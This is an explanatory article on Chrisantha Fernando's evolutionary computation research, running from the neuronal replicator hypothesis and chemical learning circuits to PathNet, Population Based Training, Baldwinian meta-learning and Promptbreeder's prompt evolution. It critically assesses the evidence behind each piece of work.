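# Chrisantha Fernando on open-ended evolution, Promptbreeder and self-improving AI

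## Where did Fernando's idea that brains might evolve their thoughts come from?

Chrisantha Fernando is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on artificial evolution, in which computer systems improve by copying, varying and selecting, roughly as living things do. In 2023 he and his colleagues presented Promptbreeder, a program that evolves better instructions for a language model and also evolves the instructions it uses to do this. Such systems matter to the debate on self-improving AI because a system that improves its own method of improvement might, in principle, keep getting better at improving itself with little human help. Fernando had already spent more than a decade asking whether natural selection could operate inside chemical mixtures, single cells and brains, and a paper on neurons that he published in 2008 contains a version of the self-improvement argument.

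Fernando began in medicine at Oxford, took an MSc in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems at the University of Sussex, and then wrote a PhD on simulating the origin of life with the Hungarian evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. This is according to a 2023 biography from HowTheLightGetsIn, a festival of ideas, which places him at DeepMind. A December 2019 paper already lists DeepMind as his current address.

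### Selection, learning and evolvability

Much of the vocabulary of this work comes from John Maynard Smith, the British biologist who wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with Szathmáry. Maynard Smith defined a unit of evolution as anything that multiplies, passes on its traits and varies in ways that affect how well it multiplies. The definition doesn't require genes or life, so a string of digits in a computer qualifies as well as a bacterium, provided that something copies it. In *Evolution in the brain and what it might entail*, Szathmáry defines fitness as the combination of survival and fertility. In a computer, fitness is the score that determines which members of a population the program copies.

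A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with changes and discards the worse ones. Suppose the candidates are strings of five binary digits and fitness is the number of 1s. The program picks two strings at random, such as 01000 and 01101. The second has more 1s, so the program replaces the first with a copy of the second in which one random digit is flipped. The copy may be better than its parent (01111) or worse (01001), but the parent survives either way. After dozens of these contests, called binary tournaments, most of the strings consist largely of 1s, even though the program never calculates which digit to change.

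Most modern neural networks learn instead by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, in the direction that reduces its error. When a program can calculate that direction, gradient descent is usually much faster than trying changes blindly. But it improves only one solution at a time, and the error must change smoothly with the weights.

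Evolvability is a system's capacity to produce variants useful to selection. In the example above, every digit has the same fixed probability of flipping. If the strings also carried a few digits that set where flips occur, selection could act on those as well, since strings that tend to have good offspring leave more descendants. Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry wrote in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008) that natural selection in such cases acts "self-referentially to improve itself", provided that the unit of evolution encodes the mechanism of its own replication. Fifteen years later, Fernando tried something close to this with text in Promptbreeder.

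### Water, chemicals and single cells

In one of Fernando's earliest experiments, *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket*, Fernando and Sojakka (2003) tested whether waves on water could do the difficult part of a neural network's job. According to the *List of Physical Visualizations*, an online catalogue, four LEGO motors shook water in a transparent tank above an overhead projector in response to the input, and a camera passed the ripples to a perceptron, the simplest kind of trainable network. A perceptron alone cannot solve XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, because it can only draw a straight line between the yes cases and the no cases, and no straight line separates these. Waves from different motors interfere, which spreads the cases out so that a straight line can separate them. With the water, the perceptron solved XOR and distinguished the spoken word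 "zero" from "one" far more accurately than it could alone.

The origin of life posed a harder problem. DNA and RNA replicate by serving as templates, but some researchers think that a simpler chemistry must have evolved before them. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had proposed autocatalytic sets for this role and suggested that they could evolve without a genome. These are mixtures in which the formation of each molecule is sped up by some molecule in the set, so that the whole makes more of itself. Vasas, Fernando and colleagues, including Kauffman, simulated these sets in *Evolution before genes* (2012) and concluded that they could not evolve in their original form.

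The simulations modelled short polymers that join and split inside compartments that grow and divide. Kauffman's original chemistry always settled into the same state, so selection had no variation to act on. Molecules that inhibit one another gave the system several stable states, but growth and division overwhelmed the effect of selection on them. Selection worked only when the model let rare uncatalysed reactions create new molecules. In 5 of 460 runs, this produced a new self-sustaining loop, or core, which a compartment could pass to its daughters or lose at division. A core made its compartment grow faster, but in a population of 100 compartments, a 1 percent advantage for those without it made it much rarer, so selection could evidently favour cores or act against them.

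A core is either present or absent, so it carries one bit of heritable information, and the number of selectable states is small. Vasas and colleagues therefore doubted that such networks could sustain open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and meaningful things without settling on a final result.

In *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (2008), Fernando, Liekens and colleagues turned from evolution to learning, and asked whether a cell without a nervous system could learn by association, as Pavlov's dog did. They designed a circuit of genes with two input chemicals, one in the role of the food and one in the role of the bell. Each input has its own "weight" molecule, and the cell makes its output when an input and enough of the matching weight molecule are present together. In simplified form, the amount w of a weight molecule changes as

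dw/dt = v · f(p) · g(u) − δ · w

where f rises with the output p, g rises with the input u, v is the maximum rate of production and δ is a slow rate of decay. The product of f and g is a chemical version of Hebb's rule, by which a connection strengthens when its input and the output are active together. The food weight also has a small constant supply, so the cell responds to food from the start.

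In simulation, the bell chemical alone did nothing at first. After one 20-minute pulse of both chemicals, it produced a full response by itself more than eight hours later, and the learned response lasted about 10.5 hours. A dividing cell could pass the association on to its daughters. Fernando and his co-authors also drew up a preliminary plan for building the circuit in the bacterium *E. coli*. They acknowledged the objection that such a cell can associate only the chemicals its designers chose in advance. One of their replies, which remained speculative, was that natural selection among molecules inside the cell might create new categories of stimulus within the cell's lifetime. *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks* (McGregor, Vasas and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up that Fernando co-authored, kept the limitation, because the genes in its networks specify which two stimuli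 can become linked.

### From selecting circuits to copying them

Long before Fernando, the psychologist William James asked whether Darwinian dynamics could explain how a brain adapts as it operates. The best-known modern answer came from Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies before he turned to neuroscience. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, reviewed the theory he first formulated in 1978. In this theory, the brain starts with a large and varied stock of neuronal groups that compete for stimulation and reward, and the competition leaves a second stock of groups that do their jobs well.

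According to *The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis*, Francis Crick called Edelman's theory "Neural Edelmanism" because he could find no units of evolution in it. Its groups of neurons compete but don't multiply. Fernando and Szathmáry agreed, and tried to identify what the theory loses by leaving out copying. They saw each group as a hill-climber that starts at a random point, changes, and gains resources if it happens to be near a good solution. A group that changes for the worse may lose what it did well before, unless it can reverse the change. Copying removes this risk because the original stays intact while the copy varies. It also makes the evolution of evolvability possible. In *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (2012), Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands later applied the same test to six such theories and found true replicators in only two, Paul Adams's account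 of synapses and William Calvin's account of activity patterns.

None of this refutes Edelman. Hill-climbing also produces adaptation, and *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, a later paper in the tradition of Fernando and Szathmáry, treats selection among neurons during development as experimentally validated, though it objects that this is only a single round of selection. Edelman's claim is more modest than Fernando's and has better evidence, but whether brains do anything more than Edelman proposed is still an open question.

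### How a circuit might copy itself

According to the neuronal replicator hypothesis, brains evolve their thoughts because groups of neurons copy one another with variation. Such copying is physically difficult. A strand of DNA can separate from its partner and pair with loose building blocks, but neurons stay where they are, and no known signal in the brain directly carries information to one neuron about how two others connect.

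Fernando and colleagues simulated a way round this with two layers of neurons, a parent and an offspring. Each parent neuron A sends a strong fibre to a counterpart A′ in the offspring layer, B sends one to B′, and so on. Such orderly projections, which neuroscientists call topographic maps, are common in the brain, though rarely so exact. Connections inside the parent layer stay fixed, while those inside the offspring layer start out weak and random. Outside input makes the parent neurons fire at random, about five times a second. If A has a strong connection to B, B fires just after A. The fibres relay both spikes, so B′ fires just after A′. An ordinary learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), strengthens a connection when the sender's spike arrives before the receiver fires and weakens it when the spike arrives afterwards. The connection from A′ to B′ therefore grows, and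 after 1,000 simulated seconds the offspring layer has the same link as the parent.

This worked without error for a row of 50 neurons with separate links. It failed with most other wiring, because the order in which neurons fire doesn't always show which neuron drives which. If A drives B and B drives C, then C also fires after A, and the offspring layer gains a false direct link from A to C. If A drives both B and C but reaches B sooner, B regularly fires before C and the rule links them. Two neurons that excite each other lose both links in the copy, because each spike weakens one connection more than it strengthens the other. A fast direct route can also mask a slower indirect one. STDP alone correctly copied 2 of 15 three-neuron wiring patterns. Less frequent stimulation, about once a second, raised that to 8.

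The next version of the model therefore added observer neurons, which compare each parent neuron, A, with its counterpart, A′. If A′ fires when A has not fired in the previous 10 milliseconds, the observers weaken the inputs to A′. If A fires and A′ does not follow, they strengthen those inputs. At the original rate of stimulation, this gave 7 accurate copies out of 15 and another 5 that were roughly right. The model still failed to copy larger networks, because activity echoed around them and created misleading correlations. In the final version, a neuron that has received most of its excitation from its own layer passes its spike to the other layer but not to other neurons in that layer, which blocks the echo.

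That made copying so accurate that the researchers had to add variation by hand, giving each copy one new random connection. In a real brain, errors in the map between the layers could supply more variation. For selection, the simulation scored both layers, erased the worse one and copied the better one into its place. A network of 6 neurons with 30 possible connections came very close to a target wiring within 300 generations. A network of 10 neurons with 90 connections also reached its target.

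The target is the weak point of this demonstration. Fitness was the distance between a layer's wiring and a pattern the researchers had generated beforehand. A brain has no such pattern, so selection would have to act on what a circuit does, as Fernando and his co-authors accept. The simulation does not show where the score would come from, or how the brain would credit it to one layer and not the other. The process is also slow. If each copy took the 1,000 seconds of the earlier runs, 300 generations would last about three and a half days, which might suit the gradual reorganisation of memories but is too slow for a train of thought.

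Later models often copy activity instead of wiring, and *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* cites speed as the reason to look beyond structural change. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021) divides the proposals into two families. In one, a row of simple neurons, each on or off, passes its states to another row, much as a strand of DNA specifies its partner letter by letter. In the other, a network copies a whole stored memory at once. In *Evolvable Neuronal Paths*, Fernando, Vasas and colleagues (2011) instead let selection act on paths through a single network.

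### Blickets

Copying a circuit from its spikes means inferring what causes what from the order of events. The four kinds of copying error described above are all mistakes of causal inference. Fernando came to see this connection as support for the hypothesis, since animals and children clearly do infer causes.

In developmental psychology, a blicket is an object that makes a special box light up and play music. Children can judge which objects are blickets after seeing only a few placed on the box. If two objects set it off together, and then one does so alone, children tend to become less sure that the other is a blicket, an effect psychologists call backwards blocking. Fernando's *From Blickets to Synapses* (2013) presents a network of spiking neurons that reproduces this effect with STDP and competition between synapses. Transmission delays between the neurons let the network learn the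 time between a cause and its effect, and after training it can simulate the events it was trained on.

Those events can reach the network through the senses, or they can be the spontaneous spikes of another neuronal circuit. In the second case, the causal model that the network builds is a copy of that circuit's connections. This makes the hypothesis less far-fetched, because a brain could have acquired the machinery for learning about the world first and used it for copying later. A model that fits children's behaviour cannot show whether any brain region actually uses this machinery to copy another.

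### The missing evidence

When Fernando and Szathmáry proposed that brains might copy circuits, they acknowledged that nobody had seen it happen. They wrote in their 2008 paper that the replicators they described might not exist, but that the paper would still show that known components of the brain could build one, and might prompt better ideas. They also pointed out that copying couldn't be seen just by looking at neural tissue, so its apparent absence proves little. That is a fair point, but future experiments would still have to show that copying happens.

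Some of the model's assumptions are demanding. One spike in the sending neuron must be enough to fire the receiving one, but measurements in the cortex found that a single spike adds between 0.003 and, at best, 0.2 to the receiving neuron's probability of firing. Fernando and his co-authors replied that neurons under heavy background bombardment, including during phases of deep sleep, can respond to single spikes. For the observer neurons, they cited inhibitory circuits that might do the weakening, but admitted that there was less evidence for the strengthening kind. They suggested looking in the loops between the hippocampus and the neocortex, where memories appear to shift from one region to the other over time, and in the cerebellum, where something similar happens with motor learning.

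Seven years later, *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (de Vladar and Szathmáry, 2015) still reported no experimental verification of the hypothesis and listed the copying of network wiring as a problem for further study. The admission is telling because Szathmáry was one of the hypothesis's originators.

The nearest thing to a test came from a laboratory at Sussex, reported in *Encoding Temporal Regularities and Information Copying in Hippocampal Circuits* (Roberts, Kern and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors include Fernando and Szathmáry. The team grew neurons from newborn rats on a grid of 60 electrodes. They stimulated one group of electrodes, then a second group 100 milliseconds later, and repeated this every ten seconds for an hour. An hour after training, the cultures' spontaneous activity showed about the same interval, averaging 97.6 milliseconds over 12 experiments. Cultures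 stimulated at random intervals did not show it. The team then used recorded activity from a trained culture to stimulate untrained ones. Over 11 experiments, the untrained cultures acquired an interval averaging 98.4 milliseconds, compared with 101.1 in the stimulation they received.

The experiment transferred a single time interval from one living network to another with good accuracy, whereas the 2008 model copies a whole pattern of connections. The interval also travelled through the experimenters' equipment. The electrodes could not replay individual spikes, so the team merged spikes into bursts and filtered out the synchronous activity that would have obscured the interval. Roberts and colleagues note that an hour of repeated pairings does not resemble natural input, and they do not present the result as direct evidence about intact brains. The experiment also included no competition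 between variants, so it bears on heredity, one ingredient of a unit of evolution, but does not test selection among neural circuits.

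## How did he combine evolution with gradient descent at DeepMind?

The neuronal replicator hypothesis relies on evolution alone to find a good circuit. At DeepMind, Fernando gave evolution a smaller role. Most of the papers he wrote or co-wrote there between 2016 and 2022 use evolution to find a network's structure, starting point or training settings, and gradient descent to train its weights.

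Gradient descent trains a network's weights much better than evolution does because it can adjust millions of them at once. *Convolution by Evolution* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier attempt to evolve the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits. After 2,500 generations, the network read only half the digits correctly, whereas the same network trained by gradient descent alone reads more than 99 percent correctly.

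Gradient descent does not work, however, when a choice is all or nothing. *CLIP-CLOP* (Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues, 2022) describes a collage program that Fernando co-wrote. The program uses gradient descent to shift, rotate and recolour cut-out pictures until the result matches a text description, but gradient descent gives no signal for exchanging one cut-out for another. Every 100 gradient steps, the program can hold a binary tournament between two collages from a small population and make a mutated copy of the winner, which sometimes contains a different cut-out. Evolution can also select on any score a computer can calculate, including scores that have no gradient.

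### PathNet

*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) applied this division of labour to transfer, the use of what a network has learned on one task to learn another faster. The usual method, fine-tuning, keeps training the same weights on the new task, and the network tends to lose the old skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fernando and his co-authors imagined one giant network that many users would train on many tasks, with evolution finding the parts worth reusing for each task.

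A PathNet is a stack of layers, each with 10 to 20 modules, and each module is a small neural network. A pathway uses only a few modules in each layer. The researchers capped this number because evolution would otherwise have enlarged the pathways until they included the whole network. The network adds up the outputs of the pathway's modules in one layer and passes the total to its modules in the next. Each task has its own final layer.

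The genotype of a pathway is a table of whole numbers that lists its modules. In the simplest experiment, the network had three layers of ten modules and a pathway could use three per layer, so nine numbers from 1 to 10 described it. The program started with 64 random pathways and picked two for a binary tournament. It trained each in turn by gradient descent on 50 batches of 16 images, and fitness was the share of images that the pathway classified correctly during this training. The program then replaced the loser's table with a copy of the winner's. Each number in the copy had a one-in-nine chance of changing at random by up to 2 in either direction.

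The program copies only the tables. The weights stay in the modules, so when one pathway trains a module, every other pathway that runs through it changes too. Fernando had evolved paths through a single network in 2011, as a model of the brain. In that version evolution also set the weights, and it performed only comparably to a standard genetic algorithm.

As the tournaments continue, the population converges on one good pathway. The program then freezes the weights along it, resets all the other weights to random values and starts a new population of random pathways on the second task. These pathways can use the frozen modules' outputs but cannot alter the modules, so the network keeps the first skill. In the video-game experiments, the frozen pathway also stayed active alongside each new one. Without the reset, PathNet transferred no better than fine-tuning.

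Most of the experiments had two controls, both using a single fixed pathway of the maximum size and no evolution. One learned the second task from scratch, and the other fine-tuned the weights it had trained on the first task.

| Second task | Measure | From scratch | Fine-tuning | PathNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling apart two noisy handwritten digits | Generations to learn both tasks (lower is better) | 195 | 229 | 167 |
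| House numbers, after small photographs | Accuracy after 500 generations | 25.5% | none reported | 35.7% |
| Small photographs, after house numbers | Accuracy after 500 generations | 35.3% | none reported | 39.8% |
| Atari games | Average score during training, relative to learning from scratch | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Labyrinth, a set of 3D games | Average score during training, relative to learning from scratch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

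PathNet did better in every comparison, but the evidence for transfer is weaker than the table suggests. According to the caption, the generation counts for the digits are totals for both tasks, so part of the saving may come from the first task, when there was nothing to transfer. The speed-up was also unrelated to how many modules the second pathway shared with the first. Fernando and his co-authors concluded that evolution had reused modules only where this helped, but the same pattern would appear if reuse contributed little to the gain. For house numbers and photographs, the "from scratch" figures come from PathNet itself learning that task first. All four accuracies are low because a network of this kind and size is too weak for these images.

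For the games, the researchers reported the best run from a search over settings. On Atari they tried 243 settings for PathNet and 45 for the controls, which gave PathNet more chances of a lucky run. One pairing also raises PathNet's Atari average considerably: after learning River Raid, it scored 6.86 times as much on Robotank as a network that learned from scratch. Without this pairing, its average falls to about 1.17, compared with 1.05 for fine-tuning. In 11 of the 36 pairings, PathNet did worse than learning from scratch. Its Labyrinth average depends even more on a single pairing, which scored 2.95. The other five average 0.93, worse than learning from scratch and slightly worse than fine-tuning.

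The protection against forgetting doesn't depend on any of these numbers, since nothing can change a frozen weight. But each new task uses up part of the network. Fernando and his co-authors trained a PathNet on only two tasks in a row, so they did not find out how many it could hold. They expected that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, might eventually choose pathways better than a genetic algorithm.

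### Population Based Training

Evolution has a smaller role in Population Based Training (PBT), a method from later the same year. Fernando was one of twelve authors, and his DeepMind colleague Max Jaderberg was the lead author. PBT uses evolution to adjust hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. The best known is the learning rate, which determines how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. Researchers often look for good settings by training many networks, each with different settings, and keeping the best network, which wastes most of the computing.

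*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) also starts with many networks training in parallel with random settings. The program periodically compares their scores. In one version, a network in the bottom fifth of the population copies the weights and settings of a random network in the top fifth. The program then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, so a learning rate of 0.0010 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012, and training continues from the copied weights. If the change helps, the network rises in the ranking and others copy it. The settings can change during training, and no network has to start again from the beginning.

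On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D games, PBT with 40 networks brought the best agent's average score to 106 percent of human performance, compared with 93 percent for a random search with the same number of networks. In English-to-German translation, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.30 to 22.65. The gain was small, but people had already tuned the baseline's settings extensively. The translation result also illustrates the division of labour between evolution and gradient descent, because selection can optimise BLEU directly, which gradient descent usually cannot do.

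The method's main weakness is that it favours short-term gains. Jaderberg and his co-authors found that populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and less consistent results, because they lost the diversity needed to escape a mediocre solution. Chen (2019), in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*, reports the same problem at Waymo, where PBT tended to eliminate networks whose settings would have produced better results later. Engineers there split the population into groups, and networks competed only within their own group. Their network for detecting pedestrians and cyclists still found nearly all of them, produced 24 percent fewer false alarms than its hand-tuned equivalent, and needed half the training time.

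PBT changes how networks learn using a rule fixed by the researchers, whereas Promptbreeder can also mutate its own mutation instructions. Researchers have continued to build on PBT more than on Fernando's other methods from these years. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) and *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) introduce variants, and *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes it mathematically. PathNet is now cited mainly as a predecessor. For example, *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) lists it among earlier ways to give each task its own part of a network.

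### What offspring inherit

A program that combines evolution with learning can pass a parent's learned weights to its offspring, which is called Lamarckian inheritance, or pass on only the weights the parent started with. PBT uses Lamarckian inheritance.

Learning can still guide evolution in that case, because individuals that start in a good position to learn score higher and leave more offspring. Over many generations, individuals are born closer to what they need to learn. This is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

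*Convolution by Evolution* compared the two on a network that generates the weights of a larger one. It built on compositional pattern producing networks, which the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley invented. Such a network takes the positions of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it once for every connection produces all the larger network's weights. Stanley evolved both the wiring and the weights of the small network. Fernando and his co-authors evolved only the wiring, trained the weights by gradient descent, and called the result a differentiable pattern producing network.

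The larger network had to restore images of handwritten digits with a tenth of their pixels missing. The small network generated all 157,684 of its parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) from about 200 of its own. With these generated parameters, the larger network had an error of about 0.096, compared with 0.076 when it was trained directly and more than 0.24 for an ordinary network with as few parameters as the small one. On characters from other alphabets, which neither version had seen, both had an error of 0.121, although the researchers claimed an advantage for the version with generated parameters.

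The weights also formed a pattern in which each hidden neuron responded to a small patch of the image, and the patch moved smoothly across the image from one neuron to the next. This is roughly a convolution, a design that engineers normally build into image-recognition networks by hand.

In a simpler test, the evolved networks had to redraw a single digit. Their average error was 0.021 with Lamarckian inheritance, 0.037 with the Baldwinian version, and 0.079 with evolution but no learning. The lower Lamarckian error makes sense when the task never changes, since the offspring can carry on learning where their parents stopped.

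Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, turned to tasks that do change. The Baldwin effect itself was in some doubt at the time. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had demonstrated it in 1987 on a toy problem with 20 binary digits, but in 2015 Szathmáry and two colleagues found that plain evolution was just as fast under some starting conditions. Those two colleagues later confirmed that the effect did help under the original conditions. Fernando and his co-authors wanted to know whether it also mattered for modern neural networks, so they defined fitness as performance after learning on several tasks:

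fitness(θ, α) = F(θ₁′) + F(θ₂′) + … + F(θₙ′)

Here θ is the weights at birth, α is the learning rate, θᵢ′ is the weights after a short run of gradient descent on task i, and F is the score on that task. Baldwinian offspring inherit mutated copies of θ and α, so selection favours starting weights from which the network can learn every task quickly.

A rival method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), finds such starting weights by gradient descent, which requires calculating how changing them would affect the result of learning. This calculation becomes unmanageable when learning takes many steps, and it fails when the quantity being adjusted is not smooth. Evolution avoids both problems. On a simple task, fitting a sine wave from ten points in five gradient steps, evolution did about as well as MAML, though the researchers acknowledged that MAML can use data more efficiently in simple cases.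 The evolved network produced a sine wave before it had learned anything.

The most informative result came from two tasks with a simulated cheetah. In one, it had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. Baldwinian evolution produced cheetahs that learned the required direction within a 30-second episode, but the Lamarckian ones only ran backwards. In the other, the target speed rose a little with each episode, and Lamarckian evolution did better because the last speed learned was a good starting point for the next. Fernando and his co-authors concluded that the Baldwin effect is better for broad or fast-changing sets of tasks and Lamarckian inheritance for narrow ones.

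That is plausible, but the evidence from the direction task comes from two runs of each kind. The Lamarckian cheetahs also kept their weights from one episode to the next, while the Baldwinian ones started afresh each time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inheritance. Later work supports the Baldwin effect more generally. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks needed 1,597 rounds of training to learn a task without prior evolution, and 148 after 4,000 generations of evolution. In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026), Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr found that both approaches consistently beat plain evolution on two kinds of graph problem, but noted that neither has ever dominated in practice.

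### Altruism and art

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), which Fernando co-authored, used evolution to shape agents' motivations. Five agents played games in which selfishness ruins the group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick an area bare. Each agent learned by reinforcement, and a tiny evolved network gave it extra reward based on how well all five players were doing. When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, this barely helped, because selection favoured selfish motivations. When all five shared a reward network selected for the group's total score, they learned to cooperate in both games and did as well as agents with a hand-designed aversion to inequality. However,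 the agents had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, which is rare outside a simulation.

In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* (2021), Fernando and five colleagues used evolution to make pictures from a line of text. Their program, Arnheim, evolves a visual grammar, a set of neural networks that build an image from a hierarchy of strokes. A picture's fitness is how well it matches the text, as scored by a model trained on images and their captions. This first version used only evolution. According to Google DeepMind's *arnheim*, the project's code page, a second version that used gradients was much more efficient, but it only works if the program can calculate how each change would affect the image. The third version, the collage program, uses both methods. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledged that by the time it appeared in 2022, newer image generators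 could already turn text into better pictures much faster. They presented their program as a tool for artists, who choose the cut-outs and can stop the process to move them by hand.

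## How does Promptbreeder work, and how good is the evidence for it?

Promptbreeder evolves the text that a language model receives, without using gradient descent or changing the model's weights. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, started from the fact that the wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model answers, and that people mostly chose this wording by hand. The best-known trick was to add "Let's think step by step", a form of chain-of-thought prompting that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. An earlier program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), had a language model write prompts and vary them, but the prompts stopped improving after about three rounds. Fernando and his colleagues thought a more diverse population of prompts would keep improving for longer, especially if the program could also change how it varied them.

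### How the text evolves

A task-prompt is text placed in a language model's input to improve its answers to a kind of question. A mutation-prompt tells the model how to rewrite a task-prompt, for example "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" Hyper-mutation changes the mutation-prompt, and so changes how the program produces later task-prompts. If P is the task-prompt, M the mutation-prompt, H the text that asks for a hyper-mutation, and + joins two texts, the two steps are

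P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

The same language model performs both. Offspring inherit M along with P, so M resembles the extra digits that set where flips occur in the earlier example.

For GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level maths word problems, the researchers supply the problem description "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The program joins this to a random mutation-prompt from a list of 56 and a random "thinking style" from a list of 39, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" The model's continuation becomes a task-prompt. Some task-prompts are sensible ("Draw a diagram representing the problem") and others less so ("Do NOT use words to write your answer"). The program does this twice, and the two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt together form one unit of evolution.

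The program scores the unit on 100 random questions from the training set. For each question, the model uses the first task-prompt to write out its working, then the second to turn that working into a final answer. The unit's fitness is the share of answers that are correct. Units then compete in pairs, in binary tournaments, so one that gets 62 right beats one that gets 55.

The mutation operators fall into five classes. Fernando and his co-authors count nine operators but describe ten procedures. The last column gives the share of offspring that scored higher than their parent on GSM8K.

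| Class | What the program does | Better than parent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Applies M to P | 12% (class as a whole) |
| | Ignores P, asks for "A list of 100 hints" on the problem and keeps the first | |
| Estimation of distribution | Lists the population's task-prompts and asks for more | 10.7% |
| | Lists them in order of fitness and asks for more | 12.7% |
| | Lists the unit's ancestors that were once the best in the population | 26% |
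| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order: writes a new M from the problem description and a thinking style, then applies it to P | 42% |
| | First-order: rewrites the existing M using H, then applies it to P | 23% |
| Lamarckian mutation | Infers a task-prompt from a correct working-out | 6.3% |
| Crossover and context shuffling | Swaps in a task-prompt from another unit | not reported |
| | Changes the worked examples that a unit carries | not reported |

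The list in order of fitness puts the best task-prompts last, but the program tells the model that they come first, because otherwise the model copied the last entry too closely. The program also leaves out the scores, which the model did not seem to understand.

The Lamarckian operator works backwards from a solution to a new task-prompt. In one example, the model had correctly calculated how many passwords contain two letters and three digits (26 × 26 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 676,000), using a task-prompt that began "Solve like a pro!" The program then gave the model this solution and another, described them as the work of a friend who had followed an instruction, and prompted it for that instruction. The model's reply, which advised breaking the question down, solving it step by step and checking for mistakes, became a new task-prompt.

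### Results and cost

The main experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, with 50 units and usually 20 to 30 generations. Every unit competes once per generation, and most runs took 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations. Each evaluation used 100 questions, with two task-prompts per question, so these runs made 200,000 to 400,000 calls to the model. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024), in the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, estimates that a 20-generation run takes 12 hours and requires the model to read about 301 million tokens, or pieces of words. The researchers budgeted $300 for their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The expense comes only once, so it matters less for a prompt that many people will use.

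On GSM8K, Promptbreeder reached 83.9 percent zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt. OPRO, a rival optimizer from the same period, had reached 80.2 percent with the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Promptbreeder's winning prompt was just the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark, and its second task-prompt was empty. On ETHOS, a test of recognising hate speech, two long evolved prompts scored 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for a one-line handwritten prompt.

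Promptbreeder also matched or beat APE on 21 of 24 small language tasks when both used worked examples, with 10 wins and 11 ties in the published scores. APE's scores came from an older OpenAI model, so differences in score may not come from the method alone. Promptbreeder lost badly on two of the other three tasks, scoring 7 against APE's 70 at rewriting sentences formally and 0 against 32 at naming what several things have in common.

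The main comparison in the 2023 paper had similar problems. Many of the rival scores came from another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Others came from PaLM 2-L, but mostly with a fixed prompt not tuned to the dataset, whereas Promptbreeder evolved its prompts on each dataset's training questions. Even so, Promptbreeder lost on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, scoring 87.8 percent against 92.2 for a fixed prompt on text-davinci-003.

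The 2024 version kept the same headline figures and raised one other result, AddSub with worked examples, from 87.1 to 89.3 percent. More importantly, it added two controls on PaLM 2-L. One uses the problem description as both task-prompts, and the other generates 2,000 starting prompts in Promptbreeder's usual way but does not evolve them.

| Benchmark (zero-shot, PaLM 2-L) | Best rival prompt | Problem description alone | 2,000 prompts, no evolution | Promptbreeder |
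|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 84.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | 94.7 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub | 74.4 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | 86.7 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| StrategyQA | 50.1 | 15.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | 45.7 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 80.2 | 60.1 | 65.5 | 83.9 |

On seven of the eight benchmarks, one of the two controls comes within about 3 points of Promptbreeder. On CommonsenseQA, the plain problem description is only 0.1 points behind, even though it wrongly describes the questions as being about maths. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50 percent. A score of 15.9 suggests that the model often failed to answer yes or no, so part of the gain there may come from fixing the form of the answer. With worked examples, Promptbreeder scored 85.9 percent on CommonsenseQA, compared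 with 87.4 percent for handwritten ones.

GSM8K is the only benchmark on which evolution clearly helped a lot, and other runs on it support this. On two versions of GPT-3.5, evolved prompts scored 65.5 and 63.9 percent, compared with about 53 for step-by-step prompting. When the researchers replaced the problem description with "Write a poem", evolution raised accuracy from 33.8 to 57.7 percent, and with "Write some text" it raised accuracy from 57.5 to 66.6. Both results are well below the 83.9 percent reached with the original description, so Promptbreeder still needs a person to describe the problem properly.

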